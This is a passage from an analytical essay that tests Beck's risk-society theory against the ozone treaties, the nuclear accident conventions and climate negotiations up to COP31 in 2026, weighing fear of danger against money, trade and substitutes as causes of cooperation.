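CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Rowland and Molina reasoned that the gases must drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off their chlorine, and that each chlorine atom would then destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. In 1974 nobody had observed this ozone loss. Even so, Americans began to buy fewer spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most aerosols. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. These governments acted because they expected a catastrophe, as Beck's theory predicts, but they acted one at a time and gave up the use that was easiest to replace.

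International talks in the early 1980s stalled over the remedy. The United States and its allies wanted a worldwide ban on CFCs in aerosols, while the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity. Each side was proposing what it had already done at home. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore did not limit any chemicals. Its members jointly acknowledged the problem and committed to joint research and data exchange, which began a shared scientific assessment. In a press release for the convention's fortieth anniversary, the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, credited it with recognising ozone loss as a global problem (WMO, 2025).

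Two months later three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by roughly a third. This loss became known as the ozone hole. NASA's satellite had also recorded it, but the software processing its data had flagged the low readings as probable errors. In September 1987, in Montreal, twenty-four states and the European Community signed a protocol to the Vienna Convention that set binding limits on CFCs.

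Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, did not think the ozone hole produced the protocol. He later wrote that the delegates had left it out of their discussions because nobody could yet explain it. The aircraft measurements that tied the hole to CFCs became public about two weeks after the signing. Benedick may underrate the hole's effect on voters and ministers outside the negotiations, but there is no good way to measure it. There is better evidence that ozone findings influenced the next round of decisions. In March 1988 an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over the populated northern hemisphere. Within days the American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. In London in 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely instead of cutting them by half as planned.

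### How the protocol works

The protocol limits production and consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Governments can count what a few factories produce and what crosses a border much more easily than leaks from millions of refrigerators. The original schedule froze CFCs at their 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut them by 20 per cent from 1993 and by 50 per cent from 1998. The London meeting set 2000 as the end date for richer countries, and a 1992 meeting in Copenhagen brought it forward to 1996.

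Governments could tighten the schedule so quickly because of an unusual voting rule. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which applies only to states that ratify it. But members can speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer members. The decision then binds every member, even those that voted against it. Members have preferred to decide by consensus, but the rule is an example of the shared sovereignty that Beck's cosmopolitan realpolitik recommends.

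Poorer countries follow the same path with later deadlines. The 1987 text gave a ten-year delay to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person, known as "Article 5" countries after the clause that defines them. China and India still refused to join. They had contributed little to the damage and did not want to pay for new coolants just as their people were beginning to buy refrigerators. In response, the London meeting set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra costs of switching. Its first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was 160 million dollars, with up to 80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

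Members may not trade the controlled chemicals, or some products that contain them, with non-members. A country outside the treaty can therefore lose its suppliers and some of its customers, and its losses grow as more states join. The treaty thus penalizes free riding, which Milinski's game did not. South Korea, which joined in 1992, depended on exporting manufactured goods, and a government in that position had to consider its export markets as well as the ozone layer.

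Every country in the world eventually ratified the protocol. Industry replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but trap heat very effectively. According to *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing note from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016, mainly because HFCs were replacing the older chemicals. Beck would have recognised the pattern, in which the solution to one manufactured hazard contributes to another. In October 2016, after seven years of negotiation and a final session that lasted all night, delegates in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to bring HFCs under the ozone treaty.

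| Countries | First limits on HFCs | Final cut from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Richer countries | 2019 | 85 per cent by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2024 | 80 per cent by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2028 | 85 per cent by 2047 |

By October 2026, 175 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, and the Ozone Secretariat reports that almost all parties have met their first targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Secretariat expects the cuts to avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100. Kigali is still an awkward example for Beck. The ozone treaty suited HFCs partly because substitutes already existed for many of their uses, and because it regulates production, whereas the climate treaties address emissions.

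### Recovery, and the CFC-11 that nobody reported

Meg Seki, who heads the Ozone Secretariat, told the parties in November 2026 that the protocol had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly than that figure suggests, because the gases stay in the air for decades. The last full scientific assessment, in 2022, expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, as NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) announces. (NOAA is the American agency for the atmosphere and oceans.)

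The ozone hole in any single year is a poor guide to long-term recovery. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusually strong winds circling Antarctica and still expects recovery later this century. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak.

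The protocol's hardest test of enforcement began in 2018, when a group led by the NOAA scientist Stephen Montzka showed that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than before. Governments had reported almost no production of the gas, once common in insulating foam, since 2010, so the decline should have continued at least as fast. The simplest explanation was that somebody had been releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year since 2012, probably in eastern Asia. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency then approached Chinese foam makers, many of whom readily admitted using it. In 2019 a second group of scientists used measuring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the increase to eastern China, chiefly Shandong and Hebei provinces.

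China disputed the scale of the problem, but it inspected factories, punished offenders and promised more monitoring. Global emissions of CFC-11 fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, roughly to their level before the rise. This is strong evidence that compliance with the protocol can be checked, because outsiders found the breach without China's help. But they could locate the source only because two neighbouring countries happened to have instruments downwind. Similar factories in much of Africa or South America could have kept emitting for years.

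Governments have been slow to close that gap. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, they discussed new stations, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on how to run them, the Ozone Secretariat reports. They also discussed HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas whose measured emissions do not match what countries report, but settled for more research and for encouraging each other to share data. Another weak point is feedstocks, controlled chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. The protocol exempts them on the assumption that little leaks out, but the 2022 assessment found larger leaks than expected, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research indicating that such leaks, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade. Governments tried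 to negotiate on feedstocks in 2025 but could not reach agreement, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

Funding is also tight. During the talks, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported an estimate by the treaty's economic panel that poorer countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion from the fund for 2027 to 2029. Governments agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new. The Ozone Secretariat calls this amount adequate, but it is little more than half of the lower estimate.

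### Fear, substitutes and trade

The Montreal Protocol shows all five signs of cooperation, up to costly changes in conduct, and every major producer takes part. Both the depth of cooperation and the breadth of participation fit Beck's theory about as well as any result could, but it is harder to tell whether the danger caused them.

Fear clearly played a part. Without the 1974 warning, nobody would have had a reason to restrict a profitable and apparently harmless product, and the decision to phase CFCs out completely came about two years after the new evidence of harm. But the interest-based explanation also fits. At the time, the American Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about 21 billion dollars and bring benefits of some 3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone,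 the agency put the benefits at about 1.4 trillion, still some 65 times the cost. These figures depend on debatable assumptions about people not yet born, but even if the benefits were ten times too high, the country would have gained by acting alone. Cooperation offered it a better result, but "cooperate or fail" does not describe its position.

The structure of the industry made the bargain easier still. The United States and the European Community produced most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone accounted for about a quarter. A few large chemical companies could expect to sell the substitutes too, at higher prices. DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986, when it had no replacement ready for most uses but thought it could have some in about five years if regulation created a market for them. An American company that expected rules at home also had good reason to want the same rules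 for its European competitors. The prospect of regulation thus helped to produce substitutes that governments did not already have, and the rules were easier to accept because substitutes were expected.

Fear explains less of what developing countries did. China and India stayed out after the danger was well known and joined once the fund existed, as Sprinz and Vaahtoranta would expect of draggers. Fear probably started the process and made the rules stricter, while money and trade led every country to join.

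Ozone also fits Beck's definition of a global risk less well than his use of it implies. At first nobody could have suspected that CFCs were dangerous, but by 1987 officials were estimating cancer cases and dollar values. Negotiators also did not have to find the threshold at which the danger began. In laboratory games, players held back when they did not know the threshold, but governments could aim to eliminate CFCs because they expected a replacement for nearly every use.

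### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

Beck published *Risk Society* in 1986, the year a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and burned. The explosion happened on 26 April, but the Soviet government did not admit to an accident until the evening of 28 April. Earlier that day, instruments at the Forsmark power station in Sweden had detected radioactivity, and the Swedes had ruled out their own reactors as the source. By the time of the Soviet admission, the fallout had crossed several borders.

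Governments then moved fast. In early May the leaders of seven large industrial democracies, meeting in Tokyo, called for a treaty on reporting such accidents, and later that month Mikhail Gorbachev proposed something similar on Soviet television. Over the summer experts took about four weeks to draft two treaties at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that promotes civil nuclear power and checks that states do not divert material to weapons. Its members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed them the same day.

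Under the Convention on Early Notification, a state must warn others at once if an accident releases radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. It must report the accident's time, place and nature, and the data others need to judge the danger. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily. The companion Convention on Assistance sets up a procedure for requesting help but does not oblige any state to give it.

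The case that danger led to the treaties is stronger for Chernobyl than for ozone. The IAEA had published guidelines on the same two subjects in 1984 and 1985, but governments had left them voluntary. Between the guidelines and the treaties, a reactor exploded, while nobody offered governments a payment or invented a cheaper reactor. The accident also clearly illustrates Beck's enforced communication. In August 1986, Soviet scientists led by Valery Legasov spent five days in Vienna explaining it to foreign experts. They blamed the operators and said too little about faults in the reactor's design, and the agency's advisers did not correct this account until 1992.

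However, even rival states can accept a duty to warn, because it does not require them to change their programmes. A channel for AI incidents between the United States and China would be of the same kind. But the duty has a large gap, because under the treaty the state concerned judges whether a release could matter to others. In the autumn of 2017, stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel, at levels too low to hurt anyone. No government reported an accident. European scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses spent fuel at a plant called Mayak. Russia denied that the plant was the source, and it may not even have broken the treaty. Nothing followed from the scientists' finding, whereas the government in the CFC-11 case acted after outsiders named the region.

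Neither treaty regulated the reactors. Each government still decided alone which designs to license, where to build them and when to close them, and the three surviving reactors at Chernobyl went back into service. Governments first agreed on how plants should be run eight years later, in the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994. It requires each member to have a safety law, a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, and plans for emergencies. A state that cannot make an old plant safe should close it as soon as practical, but may consider its energy needs when setting the date. Every three years members report on their own plants and question one another about the reports. The convention provides for no inspectors, technical limits or penalties, and its preamble leaves responsibility for safety with the state where the plant stands. Nearly every country that runs power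 reactors has joined, so the producers of the hazard take part, but the convention requires little of them.

The expensive changes came through outside funding and conditions for joining the European Union. Western governments helped pay for the closure of Chernobyl's last reactor in 2000. The EU required Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria to close older Soviet-built reactors as a condition of membership, and paid part of the bill. These countries gave up working power stations, a real loss, but payment and the prospect of membership explain the timing better than fear does, since the accident was by then more than a decade old.

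### After Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident gave governments a second chance to do what they had refused to do after 1986. Yukiya Amano, the head of the IAEA, proposed that international experts check a sample of the world's reactors. Several governments objected to compulsory reviews, and the action plan that members adopted in September 2011 only encouraged states to invite reviews.

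Switzerland then tried to amend the 1994 convention to require states to design new plants so that an accident could not contaminate the surrounding land for years, and to use the same aim as a guide when upgrading old ones. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, and in February 2015 members settled for the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which repeats the aim but is not legally binding. The European Union, by contrast, tested its reactors against extreme events and in 2014 wrote a similar aim into binding law, with regular reviews by other members. Beck's prediction held up well in the EU, the one region whose institutions he had used as his model.

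National policies went in opposite directions. Angela Merkel's government in Germany had extended the life of its reactors in 2010. Within days of the accident it ordered the oldest ones offline, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by 2022, though the last three ran until April 2023. Beck was a member of the ethics commission that advised on this, according to Tobita's *知識社会学としてのリスク社会論*, a Japanese study of Beck as a sociologist of knowledge. Italian voters rejected a return to nuclear power by a huge majority. France kept its reactors and ordered expensive safety upgrades. China stopped approving new plants for about a year and a half, then built more than any other country. Japan shut all its reactors for a time, created a new regulator, and began restarting some in 2015.

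Differences in cost explain a good part of this. Nuclear power supplied about three quarters of France's electricity and less than a quarter of Germany's, so the same decision would have been far more expensive for France. Cost cannot explain why Germany reversed itself within months, since its power stations were the same in 2010 and 2011, but politics can. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement and a strong Green party, an earlier government had already legislated a phase-out in 2002, and an important state election was two weeks away when Merkel acted. The accident gave new force to a debate that Germans had been having for decades. France had much less of a debate, as its main parties had mostly supported nuclear power.

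Beck's relations of definition, the rules about who decides what counts as a danger, already shaped the response to Chernobyl in 1986. That spring, West German authorities restricted milk and vegetables and many parents kept their children out of sandpits, while French officials told the public that the fallout posed no risk. People on either side of the Rhine lived under much the same cloud but drew different lessons from it. Egner is right that governments disagree about whether nuclear power is an acceptable risk, and a reactor accident does not force them to agree.

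The risk of a nuclear accident is also less widely shared than that of ozone depletion. CFCs do the same harm wherever anyone releases them, whereas a reactor accident usually does most of its damage near the plant. A government can therefore remove much of the risk to its own people by closing its own reactors, though the risk from reactors in neighbouring countries remains. In 2017 the German city of Aachen handed out iodine tablets to residents who feared an accident at Tihange, a Belgian plant about 60 kilometres away. Germany could ask Belgium to shut the reactors down, but no treaty gave it a say in the decision.

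## Climate treaties since 1992

Unlike with reactor accidents, a country can do little on its own to protect itself from climate change. Germany emits less than 2 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases, so if it stopped, Germans would still experience almost all of the warming. Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, and much of it stays there for centuries, so warming depends on total emissions, wherever they occur. Of all hazards, climate change best fits Beck's definition of a global risk, and it is the one he wrote about most. Governments have negotiated over it since 1991, which is long enough to test his prediction.

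### Agreeing on the science

In 1988, before there was a climate treaty, WMO and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC does no research of its own. Every six or seven years, several hundred scientists, most of them unpaid for this work, review the published research for it, and outside experts and governments comment on their drafts. Government delegates and the lead authors then go through a short summary line by line. A sentence stays in only if no government still objects and the authors agree that it matches the full report.

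The approval procedure is slow, and oil exporters have used it to soften the wording. In 1995, IPCC authors argued with Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates over whether they could call human influence on the climate "discernible". But a government that has approved a sentence about rising seas cannot easily deny it at the next round of talks. By the time the panel finished its sixth cycle in 2023, it was calling human influence "unequivocal", and KQED reported hopes that its closing summary would give negotiators a shared scientific foundation.

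Governments can approve scientific evidence without committing themselves to anything. In December 2018 the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5 degrees of warming, although governments had approved its summary line by line two months earlier.

### Targets for rich countries only

The IPCC's first report appeared in 1990, the UN General Assembly opened negotiations that December, and governments signed the Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. This is probably the best evidence in the climate record for Beck's claim that danger moves states to act. Nobody had a cheap replacement for coal or oil, and few companies stood to profit from a treaty. Nearly every government joined anyway, although joining required very little of them.

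The convention's members set out to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but they did not say how much warming is dangerous. All members must count and report their emissions. Rich countries and the former Soviet bloc also had to adopt policies aimed at bringing emissions back to their 1990 level by 2000. The United States would not accept a binding target, so countries were not required to meet this one. The convention is based on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which means that every country has to act, but those that have done more of the damage and have more money should act first.

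The members also failed to agree on a voting rule because oil exporters opposed majority decisions. Any important decision therefore needs consensus, whereas the ozone treaty lets a qualified majority speed up cuts for everyone.

In Kyoto in December 1997, governments made the aim binding on rich countries. The European Union agreed to cut its emissions to an average of 8 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012, the United States 7 per cent and Japan 6 per cent, while Australia could increase its emissions by 8 per cent. A country could buy allowances from others, or pay for projects in developing countries and count the resulting reductions towards its own target. If it still missed the target, it had to make up the shortfall, plus 30 per cent, in the next period. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets.

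Five months earlier, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any such treaty. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol came into force in 2005 only because Russia ratified it, for reasons that had little to do with fear of warming. Russia wanted European support for joining the World Trade Organization, and it had spare emission allowances to sell because its emissions had collapsed along with Soviet industry.

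All 36 countries that took part in the whole first period of the Kyoto Protocol met their obligations, nine of them by buying credits. But much of the reduction had happened in eastern Europe before countries negotiated the protocol. Canada, which was far above its target, left in 2011 and was never penalized. Kyoto's rules were the most binding that climate diplomacy has produced, but they covered a shrinking share of global emissions. China, which had no target, overtook the United States as the largest emitter around 2006.

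More than a hundred heads of state and government came to Copenhagen in December 2009 to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. Public concern was about as high as it had ever been, at least in Europe, and conditions strongly favored the cosmopolitan moment Beck had described. On the last day, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short accord, but Venezuela, Bolivia, Sudan and a few others objected, so the conference merely "took note" of it. The United States would not accept binding limits unless China did too, and China refused any while Americans emitted about three times as much carbon dioxide per person. The two governments disagreed over who should pay for avoiding the danger, as Peter Hall had expected when he heard Beck at Harvard a year earlier. Neither based its position on doubt about the danger itself.

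### What the Paris Agreement requires

The Copenhagen accord let each country write its own pledge, and that idea survived. In November 2014 the United States and China announced their targets together, and in December 2015 governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Its members aim to keep warming well below 2 degrees above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts towards 1.5. Each must submit a pledge, officially a "nationally determined contribution", and replace it every five years with one that goes further. Each must also report regularly on its emissions and progress, and outside experts review the reports. Every five years, all members assess how far their combined pledges fall short of these goals.

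Members of the Paris Agreement must take measures aimed at reaching their targets, but they have no legal duty to reach them, and the compliance committee cannot punish them for failing. On the last afternoon of the negotiations, American lawyers noticed that the final draft said rich countries "shall" cut emissions across their whole economies. President Obama would probably have needed the Senate's consent for such a duty, and would not have got it. The secretariat changed "shall" to "should" as part of a list of technical corrections that it read out.

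Outsiders can check these promises, up to a point, against independent databases instead of relying on what governments report. EDGAR's *2025 report* (2025), from the European Commission's emissions database, estimates every country's emissions by a single method. But Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist, observes that countries on track to meet their pledges have typically set targets much weaker than what current trends would achieve anyway. A government can keep such a promise without changing anything, as Britain could have done with the sulphur protocol if it had got the base year it wanted.

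### Emissions and warming since 1990

EU Reporter, citing the same European database, reports that human activities other than land use emitted 65 per cent more greenhouse gas in 2024 than in 1990. The total rose again in 2025, to a record 54 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (Pollution Online's *Six Of The 16 Major Emitters Reduced Their Emissions In 2025* (2026) reprints the official release). These figures put 1990 emissions at a little over 32 billion tonnes. UNEP, which also counts forests and other land use, puts the 2025 total at 58.4 billion tonnes, about the same as in 2024.

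Growth has slowed, however, from an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent since 2016 (Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, 2026). *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) finds that people had warmed the planet by 1.37 degrees by 2025 and are adding about 0.27 degrees a decade, which matches the fastest rate on record.

Projections of future warming have fallen. In 2015, UNEP estimated that the first pledges would lead to 3 to 3.5 degrees of warming by 2100, and Scoop's *UN emissions report* put the figure at 3.2 degrees in 2019. The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026) gives the latest figures as 2.6 degrees if governments keep their pledges and 2.8 if they continue current policies. Health Policy Watch reported in 2025 that the projection for current policies had dropped by about one degree since 2015, so it must have been close to 4 degrees when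 governments met in Paris.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| World emissions without land use | a little over 32 billion tonnes (1990) | 54 billion tonnes (2025) |
| Average yearly growth of all emissions | 1.7 per cent (1990–2015) | 0.8 per cent (since 2016) |
| Warming by 2100 on current policies | nearly 4°C (2015) | 2.8°C |
| Warming by 2100 if governments keep their pledges | 3 to 3.5°C (2015) | 2.6°C |

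UNEP's annual *Emissions Gap Report* measures the gap between countries' pledges and the temperature goals. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog's reprint of the official summary, gives the results for October 2026. Even if countries keep every pledge, including those that depend on foreign money, emissions in 2035 will be 6 billion tonnes too high for staying below 2 degrees and 16 billion tonnes too high for the best course still open towards 1.5 degrees. That course requires cutting global emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, and the new pledges would cut them by between 11 and 15 per cent.

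The gap would be wider if UNEP had not changed the scenario it uses to measure it. In 2025 its 1.5-degree scenario assumed that steep cuts had begun in 2020. Measured against that scenario, the shortfall would now be 25 billion tonnes. In the new scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 or 1.8 degrees and then falls back by 2100, with about an even chance of success. This also requires removing some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, about eight years of current emissions. Rob Jackson, a climate scientist at Stanford quoted in Fortune (2026), compared this to stopping a runaway train and then backing it up. He called it the best hope but said it was "absolutely not" likely.

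### The treaty or the price of solar panels

UNEP claims that the Paris Agreement played a key role both in lowering projections of warming and in spurring renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). The claim is hard to test because nobody can observe the same decade without the treaty. Climate Change Tracker points out that emissions in 2025 would have been higher without renewable energy, which is surely right, but this doesn't show what emissions would have been without the Paris Agreement.

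The price of solar panels had already fallen by more than half by 2015. Germany had guaranteed high payments for solar power since 2000, Chinese manufacturers expanded to supply that market, and the price fell by about a fifth each time the number of panels in the world doubled. Climate diplomacy deserves some credit, because Germany had a Kyoto target to meet. But Germany's governing coalition also wanted to replace nuclear power, and China built up its industry largely to earn money from exports. Wind turbines, batteries and electric cars developed in similar ways, with governments seeking jobs and cleaner city air as well as lower emissions.

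Some of the fall in projected warming does not reflect any change in conduct. UNEP notes that fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecasters predicted ten years ago, while solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. If forecasters in 2015 expected too much coal, some of the apparent progress since then is the correction of their mistake. The University of Oxford's abstract of the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* gives 2.3 to 2.5 degrees of warming under the pledges and attributes 0.1 degrees of the improvement to changes in method alone. A year later the figure was back up to 2.6 degrees, partly because of revised estimates of past emissions.

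The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4 per cent that year, and attributes the fall to the expansion of solar and wind power and the conflict over Iran. In this projection, emissions from oil fall most, by 1.9 per cent, but total carbon dioxide emissions still rise because emissions from land use increase. Pierre Friedlingstein, who led the work, warned that a reduction driven partly by geopolitical shocks is not a lasting solution.

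UNEP's more modest statement, that climate policies have real effects on emissions, is much easier to accept. Most of these policies are national, though, and governments rarely adopt them for a single reason. The treaty may have worked mainly by changing expectations. Argus Media reports that about 106 countries with some 72 per cent of emissions now have net-zero targets, and so many would probably not have converged on the same goal without a yearly conference to announce it at. A company planning a steelworks that will run for forty years has to take these targets into account even if it suspects that governments will miss some of them. I think the treaty accounts for some of the improvement but well under half, although no one has a good way to measure its share.

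### The American withdrawals and the pledges for 2035

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, President Biden rejoined three months later, and President Trump's second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. Iran, Libya and Yemen were then the only other members of the 1992 UN climate convention outside the agreement. That January the Trump administration announced it would also leave the convention and the IPCC, which no government had done before. It had already cancelled the money earlier administrations had promised to the Green Climate Fund, the UN's main fund for climate projects in poorer countries.

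The American departure adds little to projected warming. UNEP estimates about 0.1 degrees, including the effect of new American policies, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) attributes 0.06 to 0.07 degrees to the loss of the American targets. The departure matters more for Beck's argument, because the United States produces 11.1 per cent of the world's emissions, second only to China's 29.5 per cent (Gratton 2026, *Global Greenhouse Gas emissions reached fresh high in 2025*). Its emissions also rose more in absolute terms in 2025 than any other country's.

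Besides leaving the talks, American officials asked UNEP to remove data about the United States from the 2025 *Emissions Gap Report* after the comment period had closed, according to e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. Inger Andersen, who heads UNEP, called this "obviously impossible", because there is only one planet and one atmosphere. Her answer closely follows Beck's thinking. The request also fits his theory, since he expected powerful producers of a hazard to fight over the rules for defining it.

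Most other governments stayed and submitted new pledges for 2035. The European Union promised to cut emissions by 66 to 73 per cent from their 1990 level. China offered a cut of 7 to 10 per cent from its peak, its first promise of an absolute reduction. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* reported in 2025 that the first batch had barely changed expected warming, and the later ones changed little. Climate Action Tracker, a group of researchers who rate governments' policies, considers the round closed and still projects 2.6 degrees of warming under the 2030 and 2035 targets. It finds that collective action has stalled for five years, with gains in some countries offset by reversals in others.

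### Belém and Antalya

The convention's members meet every year at a conference of the parties, or COP. In Dubai in 2023 they agreed for the first time to transition away from fossil fuels in their energy systems. At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, more than eighty countries wanted a roadmap for doing so. Oil producers and several others refused, and the main decision did not mention fossil fuels. Brazil offered to draw up a roadmap outside the formal talks. The main decision called for efforts to triple funding by 2035 for adaptation, or protection against the effects of warming. The United States sent no official delegation.

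COP31, in Antalya, Turkey, went worse. It was the longest COP in the history of the talks, ending two days late on 22 November 2026 without the "Antalya pact" that the Turkish and Australian chairs had proposed. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), in the final hours the European Union, Britain and several climate-vulnerable nations rejected a text that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, expressed "deep disappointment" and said there was room to reform the process.

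Accounts of the collapse differ over who was to blame. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the European Union for threatening to walk out unless the pact mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, and report that many of these countries were ready to accept the text despite its weakness on finance. Their article usefully corrects the idea that only polluters wreck climate talks, but it does not explain why vulnerable nations, which had the most reason to want a worthwhile agreement, also rejected the pact.

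Delegates still agreed on 36 items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. One moves the Adaptation Fund from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement and keeps a majority for developing countries on its board. Outside the negotiations, around 80 countries backed a goal for electricity to supply 35 per cent of final energy use by 2035. Coalitions of willing governments also kept working on roadmaps away from fossil fuels. These groups can act without consensus, but the states that most need persuading do not have to join.

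The delegates could not agree on a programme for cutting emissions, on guidance about what pledges should contain, or on changing how the talks reach decisions. All three subjects pass automatically to the next conference under rule 16 of the rules of procedure, which are still a draft after more than thirty years.

### Unequal responsibility and vulnerability

In *Risk Society* Beck wrote that "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic", meaning that wealth cannot protect people from the newest dangers. Climate change partly supports this. Climate Action Tracker puts the deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026 at more than 50,000. But when floods struck Nepal, which has emitted almost nothing, the country could claim 20 million dollars of international aid for climate losses. Carbon Brief calculated that this would cover 0.7 per cent of the cost. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general,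 said in October that "those least responsible are suffering first and worst" (Al-Monitor, *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action*, 2026).

Low-lying islands are in an even more extreme position. Health Policy Watch cites a UNEP report of September 2026 projecting that another five to ten centimetres of sea-level rise by 2050 will double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific. It adds that for these countries "the collapse of habitability has already begun". They emit almost nothing, so they have nothing to offer in exchange for other countries' cuts. Their influence comes from the consensus rule, which gives Tuvalu's objection the same weight as China's and also protects Saudi Arabia.

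The argument about responsibility began before the convention. In 1991 the Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain attacked an American research institute for adding up emissions by country in a way that put India and China among the largest emitters. They thought it unjust to treat methane from a poor farmer's rice field like exhaust from a rich man's car, and wanted to give every person an equal share of what the atmosphere can absorb. The United States has emitted about a quarter of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since 1850, while India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, has emitted 3 or 4 per cent.

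Europeans now emit 7.1 tonnes per person each year, close to the world average of 6.6 tonnes and less than the average in China. By some counts, China's total emissions since 1850 also exceed the European Union's. Yet who has to pay still depends on the lists of 1992, which leave out China, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. Rich countries rightly want these newer emitters to contribute, and developing countries rightly reply that the old debt remains unpaid.

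In Copenhagen, rich countries promised 100 billion dollars a year in climate finance by 2020, but they did not reach that sum until 2022, mostly with loans. At Baku in 2024, they promised to lead in raising 300 billion a year by 2035, far below the 1.3 trillion that developing countries had asked for. At COP31 in Antalya, governments could not agree on whether to adopt a 120 billion dollar target for adaptation. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) lists finance, equity and historic responsibility among the widening rifts that the summit's failure exposed.

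Rich countries have been especially careful to avoid the word "compensation". In 1991, small island states proposed an international insurance pool to cover losses from rising seas. When the Paris Agreement recognised "loss and damage", the accompanying decision said that the article on it provides no basis for liability or compensation. Governments set up a fund for such losses in 2022, but contributions are voluntary. Beck defines global risks as non-compensable, but rich countries in these negotiations have a further reason to leave losses uncompensated, because paying compensation would admit a debt.

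Since the start of 2026, the European Union has put a carbon charge on imports such as steel and cement so that its producers do not lose business to countries with weaker rules. The charge penalises free riding, as the ozone treaty's trade rules do, but the European Union adopted it alone. Many developing countries denounced it at Antalya as a unilateral measure.

Beck's theory allows for this inequality, since he said that those who profit from a risk can often export it. But he expected a shared danger to give people a common perspective, and here it has also given them a precise account of their obligations to one another.

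### Two readings of the record

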